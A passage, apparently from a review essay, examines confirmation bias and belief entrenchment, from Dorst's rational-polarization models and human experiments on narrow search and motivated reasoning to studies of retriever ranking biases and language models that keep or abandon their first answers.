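In his model, Haley forgets each string but remembers how confident she was. She can no longer wonder whether she misread the string, so she keeps her opinion and, at every step, expects the next search to make her more accurate about the coins. But at the outset she would have turned down the whole series of searches.

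Dorst thinks something similar happens when people look for flaws in arguments. People who read two conflicting studies usually spend longer on the one they disagree with. The philosopher Thomas Kelly defended this as a sensible use of limited effort, since a surprising result deserves a closer look. But Kelly accepted that people who know they are doing this should take into account that they looked harder for flaws in one study than in the other.

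Dorst replies that even people who know what they are doing can polarize, because finding a flaw is clear evidence against a study, while finding none is ambiguous evidence. People are also better at finding flaws in arguments they reject, so they can expect to learn more by scrutinizing those. He simulated two groups that both started at 50% confidence, each better at finding flaws in studies on one side. At each step, every member examined whichever of two studies they expected would improve their accuracy more. The groups' averages moved to about 60% and 39%. Dorst concedes that someone choosing a lifelong policy would expect to be more accurate if they scrutinized both sides evenly.

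### Objections to the argument

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the ambiguity disappears once Haley's starting beliefs include a probability for every combination of what she might observe and whether there is a word. Her observations can include a vague feeling that the string looks like a word.

For example, suppose that Haley has this feeling with two-thirds of the words she misses and one-third of the strings that have no solution. After a failed search, she should be 50% confident that there is a word if she has the feeling, and 20% confident if she doesn't. She expects to find a word a quarter of the time, to fail but have the feeling a third of the time, and to fail without the feeling five-twelfths of the time. Her average confidence is then 50%, as the martingale property requires. On this reply, people will violate the property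 in practice because nobody can keep track of so many probabilities, but each violation is still a lapse in rationality.

Dorst replies that this assumes people can always tell which observation they have made. Haley may be unsure whether she had the feeling, and she can respond to a hint without being certain of it, just as a humble person may not know that they are humble. The two sides largely agree about what people do, but disagree about whether it can be rational for Haley to respond correctly to a hint she can't identify.

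Another objection draws on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who argued that people who violate the martingale property are open to a Dutch book. This is a set of bets that a person finds acceptable one by one but that guarantees a loss overall. As *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) explains, van Fraassen's bookmaker offers a conditional bet together with a side bet on the person's own future probability.

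A commenter on the LessWrong reply proposes a simpler scheme. Before the search, Haley sells two contracts. One pays $1 if the coin landed heads, and she sells it for 50 cents. The other pays $1 if it landed tails, and she sells it for what she expects it to be worth to her after the search, which is 42 cents on Dorst's figures. The buyer has then paid 92 cents for a certain dollar. But Haley has no reason to sell the tails contract for 42 cents. She is 50% confident of tails before the search, so the contract is worth 50 cents to her then, and she expects her later price to be too low on average.

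The buyer could instead wait and buy the tails contract after the search, at the price that matches Haley's rational confidence. The buyer would then lose 17 cents when the coin landed tails and gain 17 or 50 cents when it landed heads, an average profit of about 8 cents per coin. Dorst's proof that Haley is safe from Dutch books covers only bets whose terms don't depend on how the search went. He could reply that nobody can set such prices without knowing what it is rational for Haley to believe, and that she could infer from the price how the coin landed. Even so, she would do better not to bet at her own odds, which counts against calling them rational.

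Another difficulty with the long series of searches is that Haley knows the coins are fair. After 1,000 searches she will believe that about 583 coins landed heads, though the chance of at least that many is about one in ten million. Dorst says she can't correct this because she doesn't know which judgments are too high, and would expect lowering any one of them to make it less accurate. But in his model, strings without a solution outnumber missed words by two to one, so Haley would be more accurate on average if she lowered her confidence slightly after every failed search.

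If Dorst is right, a test for predictable updating such as He and colleagues' Martingale Score could flag some rational updates. But his argument would justify only updates that can be expected to improve accuracy, and he claims only that real polarization might be rational.

### Beliefs that start out strong

In *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler defence that doesn't depend on ambiguity. They describe a "tenacious Bayesian" who is 90% confident in one of five answers and gives 2.5% to each of the others. When noisy evidence begins to favour one of the other answers, the Bayesian's view hardly changes for a long time. Two such Bayesians who are confident in different wrong answers can move further apart for a while, although they will agree in the long run.

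This behaviour need not involve any bias. The tenacious Bayesian starts with odds of 36 to 1 against the true answer. If each document multiplies the odds in favour of the true answer by 1.5, nine documents will make the two answers about equally likely. Someone who started at even odds would be at 38 to 1 in favour of the true answer after the same nine. Both give each document the same weight and differ only in their starting odds. A biased reader might multiply the odds by only 1.2 because the documents were unwelcome, and would need 20 of them to shift the odds by the same amount.

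The Bayesian is right to require a lot of evidence before giving up the belief if the 90% reflects earlier evidence. But if the 90% came from a one-sided sample, Bayes' rule will carry the mistake forward.

Brody and colleagues also suggest that rational thinkers generally avoid becoming more uncertain, but Bayes' rule doesn't support this. If evidence is eight times as likely if a belief is false as if it is true, someone who was 90% confident in the belief should drop to 53%, which makes them more uncertain.

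Most of their paper defends a preference for sources that share one's views. Their model uses quantum probability, in which the order of evidence can affect the conclusion. The more confident a person is in a hypothesis, the closer the most useful source's view is to it.

Such a source can still reveal that a hypothesis is false, however. A source fully aligned with a hypothesis always gives a positive answer if the hypothesis is true, so a negative answer refutes it. With the settings in one of Brody and colleagues' examples, if a person who is 90% confident consults the best source, their confidence will usually rise to about 92%, but about one time in 50 it will fall to 8%. Someone who can change their mind that much after one answer is not entrenched. Brody and colleagues assume that no source is deceptive, and warn that confirmation bias can be harmful when one is.

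### A reasonable policy and a supported belief

These defences mostly concern what to examine and how closely, and choosing sensibly doesn't guarantee that the resulting belief is justified. Dorst (2024), in *Ideological Bayesians*, points out that the usual proof that Bayesians reach the truth assumes they update on all their evidence. People have to attend to some questions and ignore others, and this can bias them if the questions they ask are correlated with what they see. When reading uses up limited resources, as in the model by Halpern and colleagues, it can be reasonable to stop early, but doing so adds no evidence.

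Suppose a reviewer has ten studies on each side of a question and time to check only ten. She checks the ten that contradict her view, because she is good at spotting their mistakes, and finds serious flaws in five. This may be the best use of her time. But if she has no reason to think the studies on her own side are better, she should expect about five of those to be flawed too. Her evidence then favors neither side, and she would be wrong to conclude that ten sound studies support her and only five oppose her.

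## Experiments on people: narrow search, neglected cues and motivated reasoning

The reviewer who checked only the studies she disagreed with could avoid her mistake by taking into account that she hadn't checked the others. Psychologists have found that people often fail to make this kind of correction, even when they have no reason to prefer one answer. Other experiments test for the effect of wanting an answer to be true, which is harder to demonstrate.

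### Testing a rule with examples that fit it

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The students proposed other sets of three numbers, gave their reason for each set, and learned whether the set followed the rule. They were to announce the rule only when highly confident of it. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order", but most students first thought of something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". A student with that idea who tried only sets like 8, 10, 12 heard "yes" every time, because every set that goes up by two is also in increasing order.

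Six students gave the right rule at their first announcement, and 21 found it eventually. The six had tried eight sets on average before that announcement, while those who began with a wrong rule had tried fewer than four. The ratio of sets that conflicted with a student's ideas to sets that agreed with them averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the others. The students had nothing to gain from any particular rule, so a wish to believe is unlikely to explain the wrong answers.

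Many students found the right rule soon after Wason told them theirs was wrong. Thirteen announced exactly one wrong rule, and ten of these got the next one right. Others made little use of the correction. One student began with "add two each time". When told this was wrong, she announced that the middle number was the average of the other two, then that neighbouring numbers differed by the same amount, and then that one always adds the same number. These are nearly the same rule in different words. She found the right one only after trying 1, 4, 9. Wason compared such rewording to magical thinking, in which people blame a failed spell on how someone pronounced it.

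*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) argues that the students' method is often a good one. The paper calls it a positive test strategy, which means examining cases where the hypothesis predicts that something will happen. Such a test can still prove the hypothesis wrong. If Wason's rule had been "three even numbers", a student who believed in "numbers that go up by two" could have tried 1, 3, 5 and heard "no". Wason's task is unusual because every sequence that fit a student's rule also fit the true one, so no positive test could prove the student wrong.

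Positive tests are especially useful when the thing to be explained is rare. Suppose 100 people in a population of 10,000 have a disease, and a doctor's hypothesis also picks out 100 people, of whom only 50 are ill. Examining someone the hypothesis picks out has a 50% chance of revealing an error, compared with about 0.5% for someone among the other 9,900. In general, if the hypothesis picks out the right number of cases, and these make up a fraction p of the total, positive tests reveal errors (1 − p)/p times as often as negative ones, which is 99 times as often in this example.

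The checkout agent would have done better with a real positive test, such as listing the periods with database warnings and checking whether timeouts occurred in them. It looked only for the warnings, which were common, so it never learned that many of them occurred without timeouts.

Klayman and Ha also describe a version of Wason's task in which the experimenter called each set either "DAX" or "MED" instead of saying yes or no. People did much better, although they proposed even fewer sets that they expected to fail. They treated MED as a second rule and looked for examples of it. A developer could similarly ask an agent to look for evidence *for* a payment fault, whatever the agent currently believes.

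### Cues that people stop checking

Wason's students could test any numbers without penalty. When a test risks a penalty, people may stop running the tests that would correct them. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call the result a learning trap, a stable false belief that survives extensive experience. They found that people often fell into one when they paid attention to too few features of the things they were judging, even with several changes meant to prevent it.

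In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) used a version of Rich and Gureckis's task to study early losses. Participants played beekeepers and decided whether to approach or avoid cartoon bees. The bees differed in their number of legs, number of wings and body pattern, and two of these features together determined which bees were dangerous. For one participant, bees with two legs and a dotted body might be dangerous and all others harmless. Approaching a harmless bee earned one point, approaching a dangerous one lost three, and avoiding a bee had no effect on the score.

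A participant who noticed only legs would have good reason to avoid two-legged bees. Half are dotted and lose the participant three points, and half are striped and earn one, so approaching one loses a point on average. But a participant who avoids them all makes the same kind of mistake as Schwartzstein's student and will never learn that the striped ones are harmless.

Liu and colleagues varied the feedback and the order of the first 24 bees. Some participants learned whether each bee was dangerous, while others learned this only for the bees they approached. In the early-loss order, participants met the dangerous bees before one of the harmless kinds, so a single feature seemed to explain the losses. In another order, they met every harmless kind before the first dangerous bee. The table shows the percentage of participants in each group (75 to 80 people) who were using a one-feature rule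 at the end.

| Order of the first bees | Feedback on every bee | Feedback only on approached bees |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.3% | 21.3% |
| Early losses suggest one feature | 8% | 42.7% |
| All harmless kinds come first | 3.7% | 28.9% |

When people got feedback on every bee, most avoided the trap, even after misleading early losses. This suggests that the trapped participants mainly lacked evidence, and would probably have used it if they had seen it.

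Preventing the trap was harder than encouraging it. Showing people every harmless kind first did not increase the share who learned the correct two-feature rule, and it reduced use of the one-feature rule only in a repeat of the experiment with different pictures. Liu and colleagues estimated how evenly people divided their attention, and found that early losses narrowed attention when people got feedback only if they approached. They inferred attention from participants' choices, so the estimates aren't independent evidence that attention caused those choices.

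People who explore more can avoid the false beliefs that narrow search produces. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* found that preschool and early school-aged children approached more of the options than adults did and learned the true structure better. Exploring can lose points in the short run, so an adult trying to maximize points might avoid it.

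### What people type into a search engine

The results of an internet search depend on the words a person chooses. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, studied this in 21 experiments with 9,906 participants. They argue that people's beliefs influence their search terms, and that search engines designed to return the most relevant results then give them one-sided information.

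The researchers asked people for their views on topics such as caffeine, nuclear energy and crime rates, then asked what search term they would use to learn more. Most people's terms favoured neither side, but people who thought caffeine was healthy were more likely to choose terms about its benefits. The correlations between belief and search term ranged from 0.13 to 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.34 when people chose a food or drink they were unsure about. These relationships are weak, with beliefs accounting for about 2% to 12% of the variation in search terms.

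In the studies that asked, only 5% to 11% of participants said they were trying to confirm what they believed, and the effects remained when Leung and Urminsky excluded them. Self-reports can miss a motive, but someone can also type "caffeine benefits" simply because they want to know what the benefits are.

The search results had a larger effect. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for one of two opposing phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and then asked for their opinions. The two groups' opinions differed by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations, depending on the topic. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary.) In another experiment, with 346 students, 52% of those who had searched for caffeine's benefits took a caffeinated energy drink home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

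These participants knew they had typed a one-sided phrase, so they could have discounted the results. Some change in belief was reasonable, since the pages could contain real information, but differences this large suggest that many people corrected too little. Leung and Urminsky tested a simple remedy by asking people, before they searched, how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs. This reduced the difference between the groups from 1.67 points to 0.87 on a seven-point scale. Asking people to run a second search did not noticeably help, although that experiment had only 130 participants.

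A further experiment recorded people's initial beliefs, search terms and final beliefs. Among people who used their own search terms, each extra point of initial belief predicted 0.64 extra points of final belief. Among those who all searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks", the figure was 0.55, so broader results only slightly weakened the link between initial and final beliefs. The direction of people's search terms accounted for 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%. The rest came from other factors, which could include sensible reliance on what people already knew. A single search therefore did little to entrench beliefs in this experiment, though the effect could accumulate over an agent's many searches.

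Chatbots can have the same effect as search engines. In an experiment with 774 people, Leung and Urminsky showed each participant ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposing queries, using GPT-3.5. The two groups' beliefs about gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy differed by about half a standard deviation, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. A version of Microsoft's Bing that used GPT-4 only sometimes turned a one-sided query into a balanced one, and searches about caffeine on Bing still led people towards the side they had searched for.

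Leung and Urminsky also built two chatbots that answered people's own questions about age and mental ability. One gave the most relevant answer in about 250 words, and the other covered several perspectives at the same length. The 793 participants found the two about equally useful and relevant. Those who received the broader answers had a more positive view of ageing (3.98 versus 3.40, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations). Leung and Urminsky interpret this as a sign that the broader answers changed beliefs more. However, they compared the groups only after they had received the answers, and a more positive view isn't necessarily a more accurate one.

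Broader search results can help only people who are willing to use them. Leung and Urminsky chose topics on which they expected people to be fairly open-minded. They caution that broader results may have less effect on politically divisive questions, where people may resist contrary evidence.

### When people may want an answer

Kunda's account of motivated reasoning suggests that people resist evidence they dislike by holding it to a higher standard, since ignoring it altogether would be hard to justify. In a well-known experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) gave evidence on both sides of the death penalty debate to people with established views on it. Unlike the trapped beekeepers, these participants had the contrary evidence in front of them, but as Leung and Urminsky describe it, they mostly accepted the evidence that supported their views and ignored or dismissed the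 rest.

But a person can judge two studies differently without wanting either to be right. Suppose a reader is 90% confident that the death penalty deters murder and thinks that any study has an even chance of being sound. A sound study gives the true answer, and a flawed one is equally likely to give either answer. If a study finds that the death penalty deters murder, the reader's probability that it is sound should rise to

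0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 64%.

If it finds the opposite, the probability should fall to

0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 17%.

The reader is right to trust the first study more. But after reading one study of each kind, the reader should still be 90% confident about the death penalty, because the two findings cancel out. The calculation therefore explains the unequal ratings but not why the two sides would move further apart, as Lord and colleagues reported. People need not want a particular conclusion to be true for that to happen, because the unequal scrutiny Dorst describes could also cause it.

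Researchers who study selective exposure examine which information people choose. In a meta-analysis of many such studies, William Hart and colleagues identified two motives that affect this choice. According to *How Confidence in Prior Attitudes, Social Tag Popularity, and Source Credibility Shape Confirmation Bias*, people who want to defend their views choose information that agrees with them, while people who want to be accurate may choose information that doesn't. Someone who thinks the other side's arguments are usually poor also has less reason to read them.

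### Separating a wish from an expectation

In politics, people often want to believe what they already expect to be true, which makes their motives hard to detect, as Little and Nunnari (2025) explain in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*. Someone who is confident because of a wish can respond to new evidence in the same way as someone who is confident because of earlier evidence. If the wish affects only the starting belief and not how the person handles later evidence, almost no experiment could reveal it.

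One solution is to study a conclusion that people want but do not expect. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* gave people reason to think their health was at risk and then let them choose what to read. They tended to choose reassuring information, perhaps even when it conflicted with an opinion they already held. This suggests that a wish guided their choice, because defending that opinion would have led them to choose the opposite. The paper describes its conclusions as tentative.

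*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) removes the influence of expectations in another way. Participants estimate a figure, such as one about crime or immigration, by choosing a value that they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. A source then tells them that the truth is higher or lower than their estimate, and they judge whether the source is truthful. They should expect either message with probability 0.5 whether the source is truthful or not, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the message gives no information about the source. Participants nevertheless trusted sources more when the message was politically attractive to them. The method depends on estimates that match what participants believe. Someone who privately thought the truth was 60% likely to be higher would have good reason to trust "higher" a little more.

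Little and Nunnari varied the order of the evidence in two experiments, each with 1,500 Americans who judged real ballot proposals. A Bayesian should reach the same final belief whatever order the information comes in. But if learning which answer is desirable changes how people read the other evidence, learning it first should have more effect than learning it later.

In the first experiment, participants learned which party's politicians supported a proposal and read an argument for or against it. Support from their own party's politicians, rather than the other party's, raised their willingness to vote for the proposal by about 12 percentage points. Participants also found arguments that agreed with their initial views more persuasive. The experiment gave no evidence that party loyalty changed how people read the argument, though both results could look like motivated reasoning. The parties'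 positions had no more effect when participants learned them before the argument than when they learned them afterwards.

In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to write an argument for or against each proposal, with a bonus if it was persuasive. The assigned side was no evidence of whether the proposal was good, but people who learned their side after reading the evidence became 7.1 points more favourable if they had to argue for the proposal instead of against it. Learning the side first added another 4.7 points. The effects were about half as large when participants could earn money by correctly judging how many other people would support the proposal.

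It is unclear whether these people *wanted* to believe their side. Someone who must write an argument has a practical reason to look for useful points, and may become convinced without wanting to be. Order can also matter without any motive, as in the models by Halpern and colleagues, where readers stop early or remember little. The second experiment is more informative because the goal that came first had no bearing on the truth.

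Accuracy incentives have a similar limitation. If paying people for correct answers reduces a bias, the payment may have outweighed their wish for a particular conclusion, or it may just have made them try harder. Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that a convincing test must change the wish itself, and that earlier studies have not done this cleanly.

*Bayesian or biased?* found that people who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the beliefs that an unbiased Bayesian would hold. It found little support for some researchers' suggestion that better reasoners are more prone to political bias because they are better at defending what they want to believe.

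### What would count as a motive in a machine

An AI agent's equivalent of a wish could come from its training or from an instruction to defend one side. One-sided searches, neglected clues and doubts about contrary evidence are only weak signs of such a motive. The experiments on people, some of which researchers have since repeated with language models, suggest stronger signs:

1. The agent's conclusion changes when a researcher changes which answer it has an incentive to reach, even though the evidence and its initial confidence stay the same.
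2. The incentive has a larger effect if the agent learns about it before reading the evidence than if it learns about it afterwards.
3. The agent trusts a source more for giving the favoured answer, even though it considered both answers equally likely beforehand.
4. The agent looks for support for an answer that it has an incentive to reach but does not expect to be true.
5. The agent gives up part of its reward to avoid contrary evidence that it has reason to think would be useful. *Selective exposure bias predicts views on diversity over time* used a similar measure with people, who could enter a lottery for 10 euros by reading arguments against their view or one for 7 euros by reading arguments that agreed with it.

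## Tests of the retriever and the reader on their own

Looking for those signs requires a complete agent with something to gain, but researchers can also test one component at a time. They can give a retriever a query and two passages and record which one scores higher, or give a reader all the evidence and see what it concludes. Errors in these tests would help explain how agents fail to obtain contrary evidence, if the retriever ranks it too low, or fail to use it, if the reader reaches the wrong conclusion even with all the evidence.

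### How a dense retriever ranks passages

The checkout agent missed the payment log because it searched for a word that the log did not contain. A dense retriever can find passages that share no words with the query. It uses a language model to turn the query and each passage into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and scores each passage by how close its vector is to the query's. One common measure of closeness is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors' numbers position by position and adds up the results. Another is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which ignores their lengths.

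Suppose each vector has only two numbers. The query "database fault behind checkout timeouts" has the vector (0.8, 0.6), a database warning has (0.9, 0.4), and the payment log has (0.2, 0.9). The warning scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96 and the log scores 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.70, so the retriever ranks the warning first. Yet in the earlier example, the warning multiplied the odds of a database fault by only 1.2, while the payment log divided them by 8. The retriever compares each passage only with the query and doesn't calculate a likelihood ratio.

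### Features that raise a passage's score

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, measured which features of a document affect its score. They built pairs of documents that differed in one feature and compared their scores, using 250 queries for each feature. The retrievers gave higher scores to documents that were short, put the relevant sentence first, repeated the name in the query, or spelled that name as the query did. For the question "When was Seyhun born?", a passage that called the Iranian architect "Seyhun" scored higher than the same passage with the name "Houshang Seyhoun", although both gave his date of birth.

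They then combined these features in a document that did not contain the answer. One query asked who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. The first document named the game three times and otherwise mentioned only its mixed reviews. The second contained a sentence naming Ubisoft as the publisher, surrounded by text about a Nigerian town. In pairs like this one, even the best retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. When language models answered questions from the documents the retrievers favoured, their performance was 34% lower than with no documents.

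An agent's own notes can have the same features. The note "Checkout timeouts: database fault" is short, starts with its subject, and contains words the agent will probably use in its next query. If the agent searched its memory with one of these retrievers, the note might well outrank a long incident report that doesn't describe the payment module's waits until halfway through.

The language model inside a dense retriever has also learned many facts, and Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested whether the answers it expects affect the ranking. For the question "What is the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy?", where the expected answer is India, they compared the scores of "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" and "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". Both sentences match the question equally well, so a retriever that considered only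 the person and the relationship would score each one higher about half the time. The eight retrievers scored the sentence with the expected answer higher in 63% to 95% of cases. The difference in scores tended to be larger when the retriever's expectation was stronger.

In a harder test, the retrievers had to choose between pairs of sentences such as "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria" and "Mukul Roy died in India", where the question was about citizenship and the second sentence was therefore irrelevant. They chose the irrelevant sentence in 37% to 65% of cases, and the largest retriever did so most often. Its rate ranged from 0% for questions about diplomatic relations to 99% for questions about manufacturers and 100% for questions about what kind of thing something is. Part of this variation is probably due to some irrelevant sentences being close in meaning to a real answer, such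 as those with "owned by" in place of "manufactured by".

Avigad and colleagues used only cases in which the model already leaned towards the expected answer, so these percentages don't describe ordinary searches. The expected answer was usually also the true one, so favouring it would often help. But they also found that when questions had several correct answers, the retrievers tended to rank evidence for the familiar answers above evidence for the others. A debugging agent could therefore miss evidence of an unusual fault.

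In these experiments, the bias toward certain answers is in the retriever and would stay the same if the agent's beliefs changed. It could still reinforce the agent's errors, because retrievers and readers probably learn from much of the same public text and may be biased toward the same wrong answer.

### What rewriting the query repairs

Many systems have a language model rewrite the query before the search. Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested in *Masking or Mitigating?* whether this reduces the biases that Fayyaz and colleagues found. On six retrievers, simple rewriting reduced the average measured bias by 54%, from 8.72 to 4.02.

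The measure was a t-statistic, which divides the average difference between two documents' scores by the uncertainty in that average. It can fall because the difference shrinks or because it varies more from pair to pair. For example, with 200 pairs of documents, an average difference of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.20 give a t-statistic of about 7.1. If rewriting doubled the standard deviation but left the biased document's average advantage at 0.10, the t-statistic would halve.

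Goyal and colleagues conclude that simple rewriting works largely by adding noise. After rewriting, the scores correlated *more* closely with the position of the answer and with repetition of the query's words. Rewriting also did little for documents that combined several misleading features. The three retrievers with reported results chose the document with the answer in 0%, 0.8% and 2% of cases before rewriting, and in 0%, 0.8% and 3.6% after.

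On these documents, a method called HyDE raised the three figures to 2.8%, 4% and 20%. A language model writes an imaginary passage that answers the query, and the retriever looks for real passages that resemble it. Searching with this longer text made the scores depend less on a document's length and on exact matches with the query, but not less on repetition. Goyal and colleagues got the best result, 26%, by training the writing model on the article they had used to build the documents, which is seldom possible in a real search.

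HyDE brings a different risk for an agent that already favours an answer, because the model has to guess the answer before writing the passage. The checkout agent might write an imaginary log about a database fault and then retrieve real logs that resemble it.

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, tested how much a slanted guess matters. They used a fact-checking system in which Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) writes imaginary fact-checking articles about a claim. The system finds real documents by matching words, then reorders them by comparing vectors. For each of 500 claims, they had the model write supporting, refuting, and balanced articles.

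The slant of a search changed much of what the system retrieved. Overlap is the number of documents that two searches both found, divided by the number that at least one of them found. It was 0.42 between the supporting and refuting searches and 0.56 between the refuting and balanced ones. If two searches return equally long lists, an overlap of 0.42 means that about 59% of each list also appears in the other.

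The verdicts changed much less. The supporting articles raised the share of claims judged "supported" by 4 percentage points over the original system, and the refuting articles changed no category by more than 0.8 points. Claims that switched in opposite directions would cancel out in these totals. The supporting slant was also weaker than intended, because Llama refused to write at least one of the supporting articles for 94 of the claims, including "5G causes COVID-19".

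Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the verdict may have depended on a few key documents, or that the different documents contained much the same information. They did not record how many of the missing documents opposed the slant, so the overlap can't be used to estimate r, the chance that an opposing document passes the filter in the earlier example. The model that gave the verdict also worked from questions and answers based on the retrieved evidence, rather than from the slanted article. In an agent, the belief that shaped the search would normally still be in the context window when the model drew its conclusion.

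### Readers that keep their first answer

Researchers test the reader by giving it the evidence directly. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) generated 900 conversations in which each new fact could support a conclusion, defeat it or leave it unchanged. In a simplified example, the model reads that red objects are generally cubic, that cubic objects are generally wooden, and that the Kitylu is red. It must say whether the Kitylu is wooden. It then reads that the Kitylu is not cubic, and must answer again with "yes", "no" or "unknown". The objects have invented names so that the model can't rely on facts from its training.

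Sadhu and colleagues took cases in which the model had just answered "yes" and compared its accuracy after a fact that supported the conclusion with its accuracy after one that defeated it. They tested nine models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, on two kinds of problem. One used chains of general rules, as in the Kitylu example, and the other used categories that inherit properties from broader categories. Of the 19 combinations they could test, 17 showed a statistically significant difference. The accuracy gap was 0.008 in one of these and ranged from 0.082 to 0.935 in the other 16.

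The table gives results for the rule problems. The last column shows how often the model wrongly finished with its original answer on problems where the correct answer changed between the start and the end.

| Model | Accuracy after a supporting fact | Accuracy after a defeating fact | Finished with its original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97% | 3.5% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98% | 31% | 48% |
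| GPT-5-mini | 87% | 20% | 2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99% | 91% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 88% | 87% | 3% |

A preference for answering "yes" could produce the same gap. A model that always said "yes" would be right after every supporting fact and wrong after every defeating one, whatever it had believed before. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need cases where the model answered "no" and then received a supporting fact. A model that favoured its current belief would tend to keep answering "no", while one that favoured "yes" would switch readily. Sadhu and colleagues left these cases out of their bias measure, so their results can't rule out a preference for "yes".

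The scoring may also overstate how often some models kept their original answers. Sadhu and colleagues describe the correct revision as a change from "yes" to "no", and say that several models kept answering "yes". But their accuracy measure would also mark "unknown" as wrong when the correct answer was "no". "Unknown" is a natural response to some of these problems, since a red object that isn't cubic could still be wooden. GPT-5-mini answered correctly after only 20% of defeating facts but rarely finished with an outdated original answer, as would be expected if it had often switched to "unknown". Whatever the reason, it seldom made the lasting errors that belief entrenchment requires.

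After each answer, the model also had to say whether the new fact had strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly recognised 95% of the defeating facts as weakening it. Sadhu and colleagues repeated the test on six other models with the two questions in the opposite order, and five of them became worse at recognising a weakening fact. Gemma 4 31B fell from 97% to 26%. These models may have worked out the effect of the fact only while answering the question that originally came first, so GPT-5-mini's score is not clear evidence that models can understand contrary evidence and still not use it. In all six models, the gap between supporting and defeating facts either remained or appeared for the first time, so the order of the questions did not cause it.

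Extended reasoning reduced Qwen3-32B's gap on the rule problems from 0.670 to 0.008. Reasoning may not have the same effect on every model, since GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers and had a gap of 0.668.

### Reasoning that follows a first impression

Reasoning may help less if the model's first impression determines what it writes. Wan, Jia and Li (2025) studied this in three small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Wan and colleagues first measured the probability each model gave to every option in a multiple-choice question when it answered immediately. They treated these probabilities as the model's initial belief, then had it reason in writing.

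Mistral-7B was the model examined most closely. When its initial belief was strong, it wrote shorter explanations, gave fewer reasons against the other options, and was more likely to conclude in favour of its original choice. Its final answer also depended less on the quality of the explanation.

These are correlations, and a model without any bias could produce most of them. A model is usually confident because the question is easy, and easy questions need less explanation. The "tenacious Bayesian" described earlier also changes its mind less often when it starts with a strong belief.

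In a more direct test, Wan and colleagues gave one model another model's reasoning for a different answer, using only reasoning they had judged sufficient to answer the question. On common-sense questions, Mistral-7B accepted the other model's conclusion in 83% of cases when its own belief was weak and 51% when it was strong. Poor search can't explain the resistance, because the model was given the opposing argument. But that argument could be wrong, and the result doesn't show how often the model was right to reject it.

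Supplying relevant facts made reasoning more useful for two of the three models. On one set of questions, reasoning raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points when the model had to recall the facts itself and by 7.4 points when Wan and colleagues provided them. Biased recall could explain this difference, but so could gaps in the model's knowledge.

### When opposing advice counts for too much

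Researchers have found the opposite error in other experiments. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind and University College London asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then showed the model advice from a fictitious second model, along with that adviser's accuracy, and compared the change in the model's confidence with the change that Bayesian updating would have produced.

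Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses the other one. The odds should change from 4 to 1 to

4 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.7,

so the model's confidence should fall to 63%. It should keep its answer, with more doubt. In the experiment, opposing advice moved Gemma 3 12B by an average of 2.58 times the Bayesian amount. A change of that size would take the model in this example down to about 37%, and it would switch. Advice that agreed with the model moved it by only 1.095 times the Bayesian amount.

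Even when the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, no better than chance, Gemma changed its answer more than half the time if its initial confidence was below about 77%.

These results are for trials in which Kumaran and colleagues hid the model's original answer from it. When the answer was visible, Gemma changed its answer in 39% of trials with opposing advice, compared with 85% when it was hidden. Seeing the answer also made the model more confident when the adviser gave no advice, although the model had no new information. This partly offset its overreaction to opposing advice. After such advice, its confidence in its original answer was on average about 30 percentage points too low when that answer was hidden and about 9 points too high when it was visible.

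Kumaran and colleagues asked the model a trivial question, which of two numbers was even, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 75% of the time, compared with 9% when it saw its own correct answer, so it was not merely copying the visible answer.

This may help to reconcile the experiment with *DERELAB*, where the conversation contained the model's earlier answers. An agent that can see its own conclusion may be slow to revise it, even if the same model would give too much weight to the same objection when it can't see that conclusion. The kind of evidence could also explain the difference. The model has to work out what a fact about the Kitylu implies, while an adviser states the opposite answer outright, and a model may have learned to defer to disagreement.

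### Evidence in a long input

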